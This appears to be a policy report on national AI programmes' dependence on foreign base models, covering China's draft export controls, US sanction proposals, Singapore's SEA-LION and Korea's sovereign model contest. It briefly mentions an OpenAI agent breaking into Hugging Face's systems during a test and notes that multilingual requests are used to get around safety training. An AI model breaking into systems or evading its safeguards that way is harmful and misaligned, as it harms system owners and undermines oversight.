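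Two of those narrower items could affect a ministry directly. The draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities, which a government needs to defend its networks. It would also prohibit exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government affairs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes these as agents that serve "key national information infrastructure", which suggests the ban concerns systems made for the Chinese state. A Chinese company would still want to ask the Chinese ministry before selling an agent to a foreign tax authority.

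### Kimi K3, a small Qwen model and a held copy

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 percent more than the second threshold allows. The final rules would require a licence if Moonshot were releasing it for the first time. But Moonshot published the weights before the ministries made their proposal, and the announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. "Public domain" must mean publicly available here, since nearly every open-weight model has an owner and a licence.

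The exemption may not cover every licence for K3. Moonshot's terms require larger commercial partners to share revenue, and Chinese officials might treat a negotiated licence of that kind as separate from the public release. The exemption also covers only what Moonshot made public. A ministry can tune its copy of K3 without approval, but if it hired Moonshot's engineers to continue the training, they might bring unpublished methods that fall under the controls.

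Moonshot would find K3's successor harder to export. It would need an automatic licence under the final rules to publish the weights, or an ordinary licence for each foreign sale if it sold only private installations.

A small Qwen model such as Qwen3.8-27B is far below the numerical thresholds. It has 1.35 percent of the permitted parameters. Supposing Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3, the computation was about

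6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

or 6 percent of the limit. It is very unlikely to be among the ten most capable models in the world, so the next model of its size could leave China freely unless Alibaba had trained it on important data. Developers often train small models on the answers of much larger ones, which raises the question of whether a restricted parent makes the child restricted too. The spokesperson said that products made with a listed technology are outside the controls. That should help, though he or she may have been thinking of solar panels. Countries with little computing power rely mostly on small models, and they would therefore lose least under the draft as it stands.

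A copy that has already been downloaded is even safer. For the ministry that downloaded Qwen3-235B in 2025, the transfer is complete and the weights are public. The announcement places duties on Chinese exporters, not on foreign users, and does not require anyone to delete or return a model.

Adopters that obtained their model privately have less protection from export controls. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, which the Chinese firm 01.AI helped to build, is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base model. An unpublished model would not qualify for the public-domain exemption, and the interim registration rule covers exports already under way, which could include continuing technical help. This would matter only if the base model met one of the thresholds or contained sensitive data, which seems unlikely for a national model of ordinary size.

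### The registration duty already in force

Licensing under the new entries must wait for a final catalogue, but a registration requirement took effect the day it was announced. Until the revised catalogue enters into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses a technology held in China for use abroad, or when a foreign entity takes control of the owner. The ministry can add further cases by notice.

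An open licence lets anyone in the world use a model, so publishing weights appears to count as licensing a technology for use abroad. The registration form is poorly suited to this because it requires the recipient, country, intended use and expected price, none of which a developer knows when it posts a file for anyone to download. Companies must also decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so a cautious developer will probably register any large release, even one that may be just outside the top ten.

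Yuyuan Tantian said that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified the post. The wording is puzzling because the announcement mentions only registration, which normally means informing the authorities, while obtaining a right implies receiving permission. If officials can hold up a registration, China already has an informal licensing system for weights.

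Both companies had foreign users long before October. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the registrations concern the transfer and licensing of the technology, and that people abroad could use the companies' online services throughout. The two quick registrations are mildly reassuring for adopters, because officials could have delayed two well-known developers and apparently didn't. But they are little evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

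The public could comment until 15 November, but the registration duty has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the ministries put a revised catalogue into effect. They can change the thresholds in the final version, so a programme choosing a Chinese base model should check the model's size and capability against that version. A limit of 1 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion would cover many more of the large open models. A narrower definition of open-source release could exclude models with commercial conditions, such as Qwen3.8-Max, from automatic licensing.

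### American proposals against Chinese models

An adopter of Chinese weights also has to consider US policy. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 started an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, connects the argument with the models' growing use overseas. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls by developing K3 on Nvidia chips. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the accusation, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary published that month.

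Members of Congress had proposed restrictions before K3 appeared. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. A narrower bill that year, the No Adversarial AI Act, aimed to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Neither bill would directly bind a ministry in Thailand or Egypt.

The ChinaTechNews commentary argues that a ban would backfire, since American researchers would lose the models while developers elsewhere went on using them. Nor would a ban make Chinese models less available to hackers. The commentary adds that the models also help defenders, citing Hugging Face's use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its response when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test in July. This is a good argument against a ban limited to the United States, but it is less convincing against sanctions, which can be designed to change behaviour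 in other countries.

The effect of sanctions on Moonshot would depend on their form. The Commerce Department could add the company to its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it American goods or technology. A listing would barely affect a foreign ministry that only runs K3, because the ministry supplies nothing to Moonshot. It could become a problem for the ministry if the two worked together and the ministry sent Moonshot American software or technical data.

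The Treasury could go further and freeze Moonshot's assets, which would forbid Americans to do business with it. Foreigners are not automatically subject to such a ban, but they can face penalties if they involve an American bank in a prohibited payment, and the Treasury can sanction them for giving Moonshot substantial support. A foreign telecom firm that sold access to K3 and owed Moonshot a share of the revenue would have to either stop paying, which would break the licence, or keep paying and risk losing its access to dollars.

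A ministry that uses the weights free of charge is in a better position. The American law behind most such sanctions doesn't allow the president to block trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied on that exception to stop restrictions on TikTok. Published weights might qualify, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The Treasury has traditionally applied the exception only to works that already exist, so the exception would protect downloading a finished model better than a contract to adapt one to a customer's needs.

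Kratsios's accusation also raises the possibility that Washington will treat the model itself as the product of an offence. It came close to this with hardware in May 2025, when the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could breach American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without the necessary permission. Weights trained on illegally obtained Nvidia chips seem to be a similar case. But the export rules would not normally cover public weights, so the government would have to write a new rule or use sanctions.

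Companies tend to avoid anything connected with a sanctioned firm, even when the law doesn't require them to. Hugging Face and GitHub, both American-owned, might remove K3's files, and American cloud companies might refuse to run the model. Washington could also require countries that buy Nvidia chips not to run certain Chinese models on them. A ministry with its own copy of K3, its own servers and a second download source in China could keep using the model through most of these restrictions, but few of the governments that use foreign base models have all three.

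The risk differs between Chinese models. Sanctions on Moonshot alone would not affect the national projects that use Qwen. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is a much larger company with many American shareholders and trading partners, so sanctions on it would do the United States far more harm. The June order showed, however, that American policy can change in an afternoon and change back within a month. A programme that already keeps a non-Chinese fallback in case Beijing restricts Chinese models is also covered against American sanctions, and needn't replace its base model because of an accusation alone.

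### Routine oversight or a lever

The Chinese government presents its draft as a routine update. The ministry's spokesperson said that officials have adjusted the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, adding and removing technologies, and that this revision targets no country. In Global Times, a state-run newspaper, Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics compares it to the export rules of the United States, the European Union and Japan. Cui adds that the catalogue keeps others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

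A fair amount of the draft supports the reading that Beijing simply lists technologies when it has something worth protecting. The draft covers AI alongside solar cells and gene therapy. The ministries consulted companies before publishing it, they propose to leave most AI technology free to export, and they chose automatic licences for the kind of release that foreign adopters use most. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the previous revision also added battery-manufacturing technologies in which China is confident of leading the world.

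But officials had been discussing harsher measures for months. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June among the commerce ministry, the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, also reported in July that the controls might appear in the next revision of the catalogue, and they did in October.

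The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) therefore argues that the draft gives Beijing leverage by making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so. China has used this catalogue for leverage before. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added content-recommendation technology to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

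A government can also use licensing to restrict exports without changing the rules, by approving applications slowly. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. It did not ban these exports, but within two months slow approvals had reportedly interrupted production at Ford and Suzuki. Approval of an automatic licence for publishing weights could slow in the same way, and the ministry could also cause delays by using its power to add registration cases by notice.

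The reading of the draft as a lever also has a weakness, because Beijing already had a lever without it. Two months before the announcement, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft is consistent with that conclusion, since it gives officials advance notice of each large release and a legal ground for refusing one, but commits them to very little.

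Webster also considers what might make Beijing refuse. Dissidents using open models seem an unlikely cause, since the state already watches Chinese cyberspace closely and running the best models takes millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible cause. If a very capable open model helped attackers break into Chinese banks, the official who had registered its release would have a problem. If Beijing refused for this reason, it would share a motive with Washington, whose June order also began with a worry about what a model could do to software.

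The evidence suggests that the system currently works as routine oversight, but that Beijing wants it for leverage. How third countries are treated may also depend on diplomacy. The spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. A government outside it might wait longer for the same installation, much as defence ministries outside Meta's list of allies have to ask for permission that others already have.

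Withholding weights would give Beijing less leverage than withholding magnets, though. A factory has to stop when it runs out of magnets, but a ministry whose supplier can't publish the next model can keep using the current one, which falls behind only gradually. Beijing would have to withhold models for many months before most civil services felt the effect, and American or French developers could use that time to win over adopters. The pressure would be greatest on users who need recent models, such as those defending networks, and on those who had put off downloading a model because they expected it to stay available. Adopters can cheaply avoid being caught without a download by saving a copy of each release they might want on the day it appears.

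## Singapore's SEA-LION: what it costs to change the base model

A fallback model protects an adopter only if the adopter has the resources to switch to it. AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, provides the fullest public evidence of what switching requires. It has built its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models on five foreign model families since 2024, and has published the computing time for several of the models.

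### From scratch to five foreign bases

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch instead of building on a foreign model. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* reports that the team decided against adapting Llama 2 because Meta had not disclosed its training data, and AI Singapore wanted a model that companies could use without copyright worries. The model was part of a S$70 million (US$52 million) initiative Singapore launched in December 2023. According to AI Singapore's model card, *sea-lion-7b*, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 980 billion tokens, using 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 22 days, though Computer Weekly gives 26 days. About 13 percent of the text was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 0.5 percent for Llama 2 by AI Singapore's count.

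AI Singapore gave up this independence with the second version, *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B*. It started from Llama 3, whose training data Meta had not published, and trained it further for two days on 64 H100 chips. The new model officially supported five languages, down from eleven. Version 3 restored the other six and came in two variants, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Google's Gemma 2.

*OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) gives the amounts of text used to adapt Gemma and Qwen for SEA-LION version 4. The SEA-LION team also adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, with 6.4 million instruction-answer pairs, according to Featherless AI's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026).

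| SEA-LION version | Released | Base model | Text used in training, before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, 7B | 2023 | None | 980 billion tokens |
| v2, 8B | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 48 billion |
| v3, 8B and 9B | 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) and Gemma 2 (Google) | 200 billion each |
| v4, 27B | August 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google) | About 500 billion |
| v4, 32B | November 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | About 100 billion |
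| v4, 8B | February 2026 | Apertus (Switzerland) | None |
| v4.5, 27B | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | None |
| v4.8, 30B and 120B | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | 150 billion and 33.5 billion |

AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on several base models, including Qwen. A July news story, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026), carried the headline "SEA-LION swaps Llama for Qwen". This is half right, because the main collection of version 4 models, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, contains none built on Llama. But the Gemma version came out three months before the Qwen one, and the programme released four models on an American base two months after the headline. AI Singapore also still offers its Llama models for download. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, told Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language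 AI*, that SEA-LION had variants on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus and would add more.

Llama may be absent from the newer versions because of Meta's release schedule. From April 2025 to August 2026, the newest open Llama was Llama 4. Its smaller model has 109 billion parameters, four times as many as the Gemma model that AI Singapore chose.

### What the team has to redo

Changing the base model can change the licence. SEA-LION's first model had the permissive MIT licence. The Llama versions come under Meta's terms, including its naming rule, and AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3* comes under Google's. The v4 model built on Qwen has the Apache licence, according to its model card, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. A company that upgrades from one SEA-LION to the next may therefore be accepting a different foreign firm's conditions, or none. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025)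 state in *SEA-LION* that they released both v3 models under the MIT licence, but the model cards list Meta's and Google's licences. Users should follow the cards, because AI Singapore can't grant rights that Meta and Google never gave it.

Next the team has to choose a tokenizer, which splits text into the word pieces that a model reads. AI Singapore designed its own for v1, with 256,000 pieces chosen to suit the region. Later versions have generally kept their base model's tokenizer, because a model's weights are tied to its list of pieces and changing the list means retraining part of the model.

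How much this matters depends on the base model. The team tested Gemma 3's tokenizer on Southeast Asian text and found that it needed no changes, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Nemotron's tokenizer is much worse for some scripts. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) estimates that it breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Khmer document that used to take 20,000 tokens would now take about 100,000, and a ministry that pays by the token would pay about five times as much to process it.

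The team then trains the base further on regional text, most of which it can reuse. For v3, Ng and colleagues compared mixtures in small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent code. The English helps keep the model from losing abilities it already has.

Old data can be less useful with a new base model, though. When AI Singapore moved to Gemma 3, its experiments suggested that the model had already been trained on the best public text in widely used languages such as Indonesian. Text that was new to the model helped more. As foreign developers collect more of the public web, an adopter's lasting advantage is likely to come from material those developers can't easily get, such as licensed news archives or conversations written by native speakers.

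Changing the base model means repeating post-training, because adjustments made to one base model's weights don't fit another's. AI Singapore merged its older v2.1 model into the Llama version of v3, which was possible because both descended from Meta's Llama 3 line. It had no equivalent model to merge into the Gemma version. AI Singapore could still reuse its instruction data. It trained both v3 models on the same 16.8 million question-and-answer pairs, although Gemma and Qwen, both foreign models, had generated 5 million of them.

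For the newest versions of SEA-LION, AI Singapore relies on the supplier for a teacher model as well as a base model. The v4.5 model was trained with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as its teacher, and the v4.8 models with a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron. In this kind of distillation, the small model is trained to match the large model's predictions token by token. This is much simpler if both use the same tokenizer, so a team that changes its base model will usually want a new teacher too. If a supplier stopped publishing its large models, the team would lose the teacher for its next small model.

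### What the tests show across bases

AI Singapore can reuse its tests on any base model. Its SEA-HELM benchmark, which it builds with native speakers, now covers seven Southeast Asian languages and includes tests of culture, reasoning and safety. The table gives average scores for the original developer's instruction-tuned model and for the finished SEA-LION.

| Base | Original model | SEA-LION version | Gain |
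|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (v3) | 41.5 | 61.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (v3) | 55.3 | 69.4 | 14.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (v4.8) | 46.9 | 51.6 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (v4.8) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 14.1 |

The v3 scores come from an older, four-language edition of the benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the v4.8 scores. They do allow an unusually direct comparison between base models, because the team trained both with nearly the same recipe. Gemma scored 14 points higher than Llama before local training, and the Gemma-based model scored 7.5 points higher afterwards. Local training closed almost half of the gap, and the rest was due to the choice of base.

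Scores vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The larger Nemotron scored 71 in Indonesian but only 5 in Burmese and 22 in Tamil. AI Singapore's training raised Burmese to 31 and Tamil to 56, but Indonesian only to 73. Speakers of languages that the foreign developer neglected have the most to lose from a poor choice of base model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares the new models only with other Nemotrons, so it doesn't show whether users of the Gemma or Qwen versions should switch.

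AI Singapore can also use its own benchmark, SEA-HELM, to check its suppliers' claims. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) ranked the Qwen version first among open models under 200 billion parameters. Google emphasises that the Gemma version ranks first for Tamil and Filipino. Both claims use SEA-HELM results, and each company chose a ranking in which the version built on its own model comes first.

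### Users and staff

People who use SEA-LION also have to switch models. On the page for *sea-lion-7b-instruct*, its hosted copy of the first model, NVIDIA now tells users to switch to another model to avoid interruptions. Switching can break software even between versions of the same model family. The sample code on the card for v4.5, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, includes a warning that a command for turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning worked in Qwen3 but doesn't work in Qwen3.6.

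Some users have built their own models on SEA-LION. Vistec, a Thai research institute, tuned the first version with Thai data, and AI Singapore works with partners on "offspring models" for less common languages. AI Singapore is their upstream developer, so each time it changes the base model they must either repeat their tuning or stay on an older version, which can create work in several other countries.

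AI Singapore has kept much of its staff through these changes. Of the 20 people named on the first model's card, 13 are among the 41 contributors to v4.8. They have already switched base models several times, and that experience is probably the programme's most useful asset if it has to switch again.

### A rough cost for one switch

AI Singapore published enough detail about v4.8 to estimate the computing cost of moving to Nemotron. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the final runs took:

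- further training: 32 chips × 186.65 hours = 5,973 chip-hours
- post-training: 112 chips × 24 hours = 2,688 chip-hours

All of these were Nvidia H200s. Nguyen and colleagues trained a different model for 180 hours on eight H200s and put the cost at commercial cloud rates at under $12,000, or at most $8.33 per chip-hour. At that price:

8,661 chip-hours × $8.33 ≈ $72,000

This estimate assumes that the number of chips used in post-training stayed at its starting level, though it varied. It also leaves out trial runs and failures. If those took four times as much computing as the final runs, which is a guess, the total would be about $360,000.

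Other switches cost more. The Gemma version of v3 took about ten days on 64 chips, plus 1,350 chip-hours of post-training, which comes to about $139,000 at the same price. The Gemma 3 version of v4 was probably the most expensive. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training 27 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 8.1 × 10²² operations. That is about twice as many as AI Singapore needed to train its first model from scratch, and 8.4 times as many as for the Llama version of v3, which took 136 hours on 64 H200s according to AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B*. At the same speed and price, the Gemma 3 version would cost about $610,000.

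Adapting a foreign model can thus cost more than training a small one from scratch. The saving comes from the quality of the base model. Qwen3 had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added about 100 billion, or one new token for every 360 original ones.

Salaries probably cost more than computing. About four months passed between v4.5 and v4.8. If all 41 contributors had worked only on the switch during that time, at an assumed $100,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $1.4 million. Computing would bring the total to roughly $1.8 million, or between 3 and 4 percent of the programme's original budget. The real figure is likely to be lower, since many contributors also work on other projects.

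AI Singapore would have needed most of that spending even if it had stayed with Alibaba, because it would still have had to post-train and test the next Qwen. The extra cost of leaving comes from the licence review, the new tokenizer, the lost chance to merge old models and perhaps another round of training on regional text. In a hold-up, only this extra cost limits what Alibaba could demand for its next model, and for AI Singapore it is probably well under $1 million. A ministry without its own data, tests and experienced staff would be much easier to hold up, because it would have to acquire them before it could switch.

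### Who has to make SEA-LION safe

The model cards for v1, v2, the Llama version of v3, the Qwen version of v4, and v4.5 all state, "The model has not been aligned for safety." They tell developers and users to do their own safety fine-tuning and take related security measures, and they disclaim liability for any harm. The v4.5 card adds that AI Singapore did not test the model against adversarial prompts, which people write to get past safeguards.

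This notice was accurate for the first model, which had no safeguards to lose, but it is harder to interpret for the later ones. AI Singapore built the Llama versions from Meta's instruction-tuned models, which Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. The cards don't show how many of those refusals survived AI Singapore's further training, so a startup in Jakarta that downloads SEA-LION can't tell from the card whether it is getting most of the foreign developer's safeguards or very few.

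Pereira is more optimistic. He told Thian that people often get around English-language safety training by making harmful requests in another language, and that SEA-LION resists this better because it understands the region's languages. This is plausible, since a model can't refuse a request it doesn't understand. But according to the v4.5 card, AI Singapore had not tested that model's resistance to such requests.

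The safety results for v4.8 are mixed. SEA-HELM now tests whether a model can recognise unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and responses. After AI Singapore's training, the larger model's score rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil and from 21 to 35 in Malay. In Indonesian, the most widely spoken of the seven languages in the region, its score fell from 55 to 49, and the smaller model's fell by a similar amount. These scores measure recognition, so a model that scores well could still answer a dangerous request.

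In early 2026 AI Singapore released SEA-Guard, a set of separate safeguard models trained to spot toxic content, self-harm and other risks in a Southeast Asian context. A filter that reads only the text going into and out of a model can be attached to the next model with little change, which is useful for a programme that changes base often, because refusals trained into the old weights don't carry over. However, the model cards leave it to users to install the filter.

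### Whether several bases are real insurance

SEA-LION is well protected against a change of strategy at one company because it uses several base models. During the sixteen months that adopters waited for an open successor to Llama 4, AI Singapore released models built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus.

Having five suppliers protects SEA-LION less against governments. Meta, Google and NVIDIA are all American, so a US rule against publishing weights could stop new versions from three of the five at once. A Chinese rule could stop Qwen. If both happened, only Apertus would be left. In mid-2026, Apertus models accounted for about 6 percent of the downloads that Hugging Face displayed for the v4 collection. AI Singapore has adapted only the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, but there is also a 70-billion-parameter version, so the team could build a stronger fallback.

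All the versions depend on foreign hardware. AI Singapore used Nvidia chips in every training run for which it has published hardware details, and it rented much of that computing from Amazon and Google. If the United States cut off access to those chips, the team could keep running its existing models but would struggle to adapt a new base model from any country.

The models also go out of date at different times. All four v4.8 models use Nemotron, while the largest Gemma version dates from August 2025. A user forced off Nemotron today would have to use an older model and hope for a newer one within months. AI Singapore is therefore protected more by its ability to move quickly to whatever base is still available than by the models it has already made.

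A fully open base model would add a different kind of protection. Nguyen and colleagues, who work at the same university, built their OpenSeal model on OLMo 2, an American model whose developer has published its training data and code as well as its weights. If the developer stopped, others with enough computing power could train a successor. OpenSeal did at least as well as existing Southeast Asian models of similar size on translation and commonsense reasoning. But it has only 7 billion parameters, and those tests are weak evidence of whether it would make a good assistant.

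For the Qwen version of v4, Alibaba provided technical support for post-training as well as the weights, while AI Singapore contributed regional data, optimisation and evaluation. For Gemma, Google's engineers helped to nearly double the speed of each training step on Google's own cloud service. No open licence covers this kind of help, and a supplier can stop providing it at any time.

So far the extra dependence looks modest. Ten months after the Qwen release, AI Singapore post-trained Nemotron with a system that can use a different base model and teacher model. But it built that system partly on NVIDIA's software, and its results table lists NVIDIA as a co-developer of the models. AI Singapore has shown that it can replace one supplier's help with another's, which is easier than working without a supplier's help.

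Beijing can also withhold help from Alibaba's engineers more easily than it can withhold the company's published weights, since China's draft export rules could cover the unpublished methods the engineers bring. AI Singapore can reduce this risk by having its own staff run the training and write down what they learn from Alibaba while the help is still available.

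## South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland: training a national model from scratch

AI Singapore trained one small model from scratch and has built on foreign models ever since. Teams in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland instead train large models from random starting weights, so they don't have to wait for Meta or Alibaba to publish a new base model. They still depend on other countries, above all for chips, and their models trail the best foreign ones by a wide margin.

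### Korea's independence rule and the Qwen encoder

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry set up the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest that gives teams public computing power and data and eliminates some teams at each stage. Five teams took part in the first stage. The target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

The ministry's guidance defines an eligible model as a domestic one whose developer does everything from design to pretraining, according to DigitalToday's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. A fine-tuned foreign model doesn't qualify. The ministry also told Asia Business Daily that any open-source parts must be "free from external control and interference".

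In January 2026 this rule eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites and part of the company that runs Korea's best-known search engine. Its model, which handles images as well as text, had passed the performance tests. But the model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers a language model can use, was Alibaba's. The Investor identifies the source as Qwen2.5-VL 32B. After the evaluation had ended, Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one made up little of the model.

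Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, explained the ruling at a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said developers of a sovereign model must initialise the weights and then form them through their own training, whereas Naver had used Alibaba's weights unchanged. He called this "free-riding on someone else's training experience". He also accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, and promised that later rounds would score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. This leaves unclear how the rule applies to a team that starts from Qwen's encoder and trains it further, since that team would have changed the weights without having initialised them.

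Two professors quoted by DigitalToday disagree about the rule. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thinks a model intended for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University considers a foreign component acceptable as long as Korea has the rights and the control to modify and run the model independently.

Naver's use of the Qwen encoder posed little risk by Lee Kyung-jeon's standard. Asia Business Daily reports that industry experts worried Alibaba might change Qwen's licence, but Naver had its copy under the irrevocable Apache licence. It also had its own encoder that it could use instead.

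The ruling makes more sense as a test of skill. The ministry was paying to find out whether Korean teams could train every part of a model, and a borrowed encoder doesn't show that they can. The ministry doesn't seem to regard Naver as a security risk, since in September it chose a Naver-led group over one led by SK Telecom to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026).

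### What A.X K1 still took from abroad

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, passed the independence check, and *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes its training in unusual detail. The model has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of text within a four-month project. Pretraining took about 73 days, starting on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips. After several days, the team increased the number to 1,536 because the chips were exchanging data more slowly than planned. The team discusses Amazon's networking system in explaining the slowdown, so it probably trained the model on Amazon's cloud.

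The design borrows heavily from foreign models. Its method for saving memory when reading long texts comes from DeepSeek, and Google's Gemma inspired a step that keeps training stable. Moonshot's experience with Kimi influenced the number of attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another. Some people criticised SK Telecom and another team, Upstage, for how they credited such sources. The ministry's experts considered this an ethical shortcoming but not a reason to fail the teams.

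Borrowing foreign designs creates almost no dependency risk. DeepSeek can't withdraw the method it has published. If foreign laboratories stopped publishing, SK Telecom would lose access to their future ideas, but it could keep training models with the ones it has.

The training data is a less obvious link to foreign models. SK Telecom used its small model A.X 4.0 Light to rewrite Korean web pages as training text for A.X K1. It also used a group of open-source models, including its own A.X 4.0, to turn difficult documents into worked examples of reasoning. SK Telecom had built the A.X 4.0 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Although A.X K1 contains none of Alibaba's weights, part of its training text came from models derived from Qwen2.5.

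The ministry's rule allows training on text generated by other models, although such text may have shaped A.X K1 more than an encoder shaped Naver's model. SK Telecom has copies of the models that generated this text, so it could keep using them if Alibaba stopped publishing models. Those copies would become less useful as SK Telecom's own models improved.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* compares A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models. The scores below are for versions that reason step by step before answering.

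| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench in Korean (programming) | 73.1 | 66.2 | 55.9 |
| KMMLU (general knowledge in Korean) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional exams) | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| KoBALT (Korean language) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

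These are good results for a first model of this size, particularly in mathematics. But the Chinese models did better on Korean professional exams and much better on tests of the Korean language, where a national model should have its clearest advantage. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, A.X K1 scored below both Chinese models on all three versions of KMMLU. SK Telecom attributes the shortfalls mainly to having less computing power.

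A.X K1 gained more from having its own tokenizer, which encodes a typical passage of Korean in 527 tokens, 42 percent fewer than Qwen3's 906. The saving applies every time someone uses the model. Teams that adapt a foreign model usually have to keep its tokenizer.

### Later rounds and a second Korean programme

The ministry eliminated a second team in January for weak scores, and in February it added a small company, Motif Technologies. The four teams submitted new models for the August round. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) lists the models' sizes and their scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

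| Team | Parameters | Index score | Share of the best score (63) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 314 billion | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

A Claude Opus model had the best score, 63, so a Korean model would have needed about 60 to reach 95 percent of that. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives a slightly lower threshold, 57, but no team came close.

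Motif had the highest index score and perhaps the strongest claim to independence, since it designed its own architecture, tokenizer and training algorithm. It lost because users rated its model poorly and the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so its 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points in the final mark. The contest rewarded models that people found useful over the one nearest the frontier. That is reasonable for public services, but it does little to close the gap with foreign models.

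A quarter of the marks also depended on a test run by a foreign company, Artificial Analysis. When critics suspected that a team had tuned its model to the test, the ministry asked the company to investigate, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). This dependence is mild because Korea's National Information Society Agency already runs tests worth another 15 points and could expand them if Artificial Analysis withdrew.

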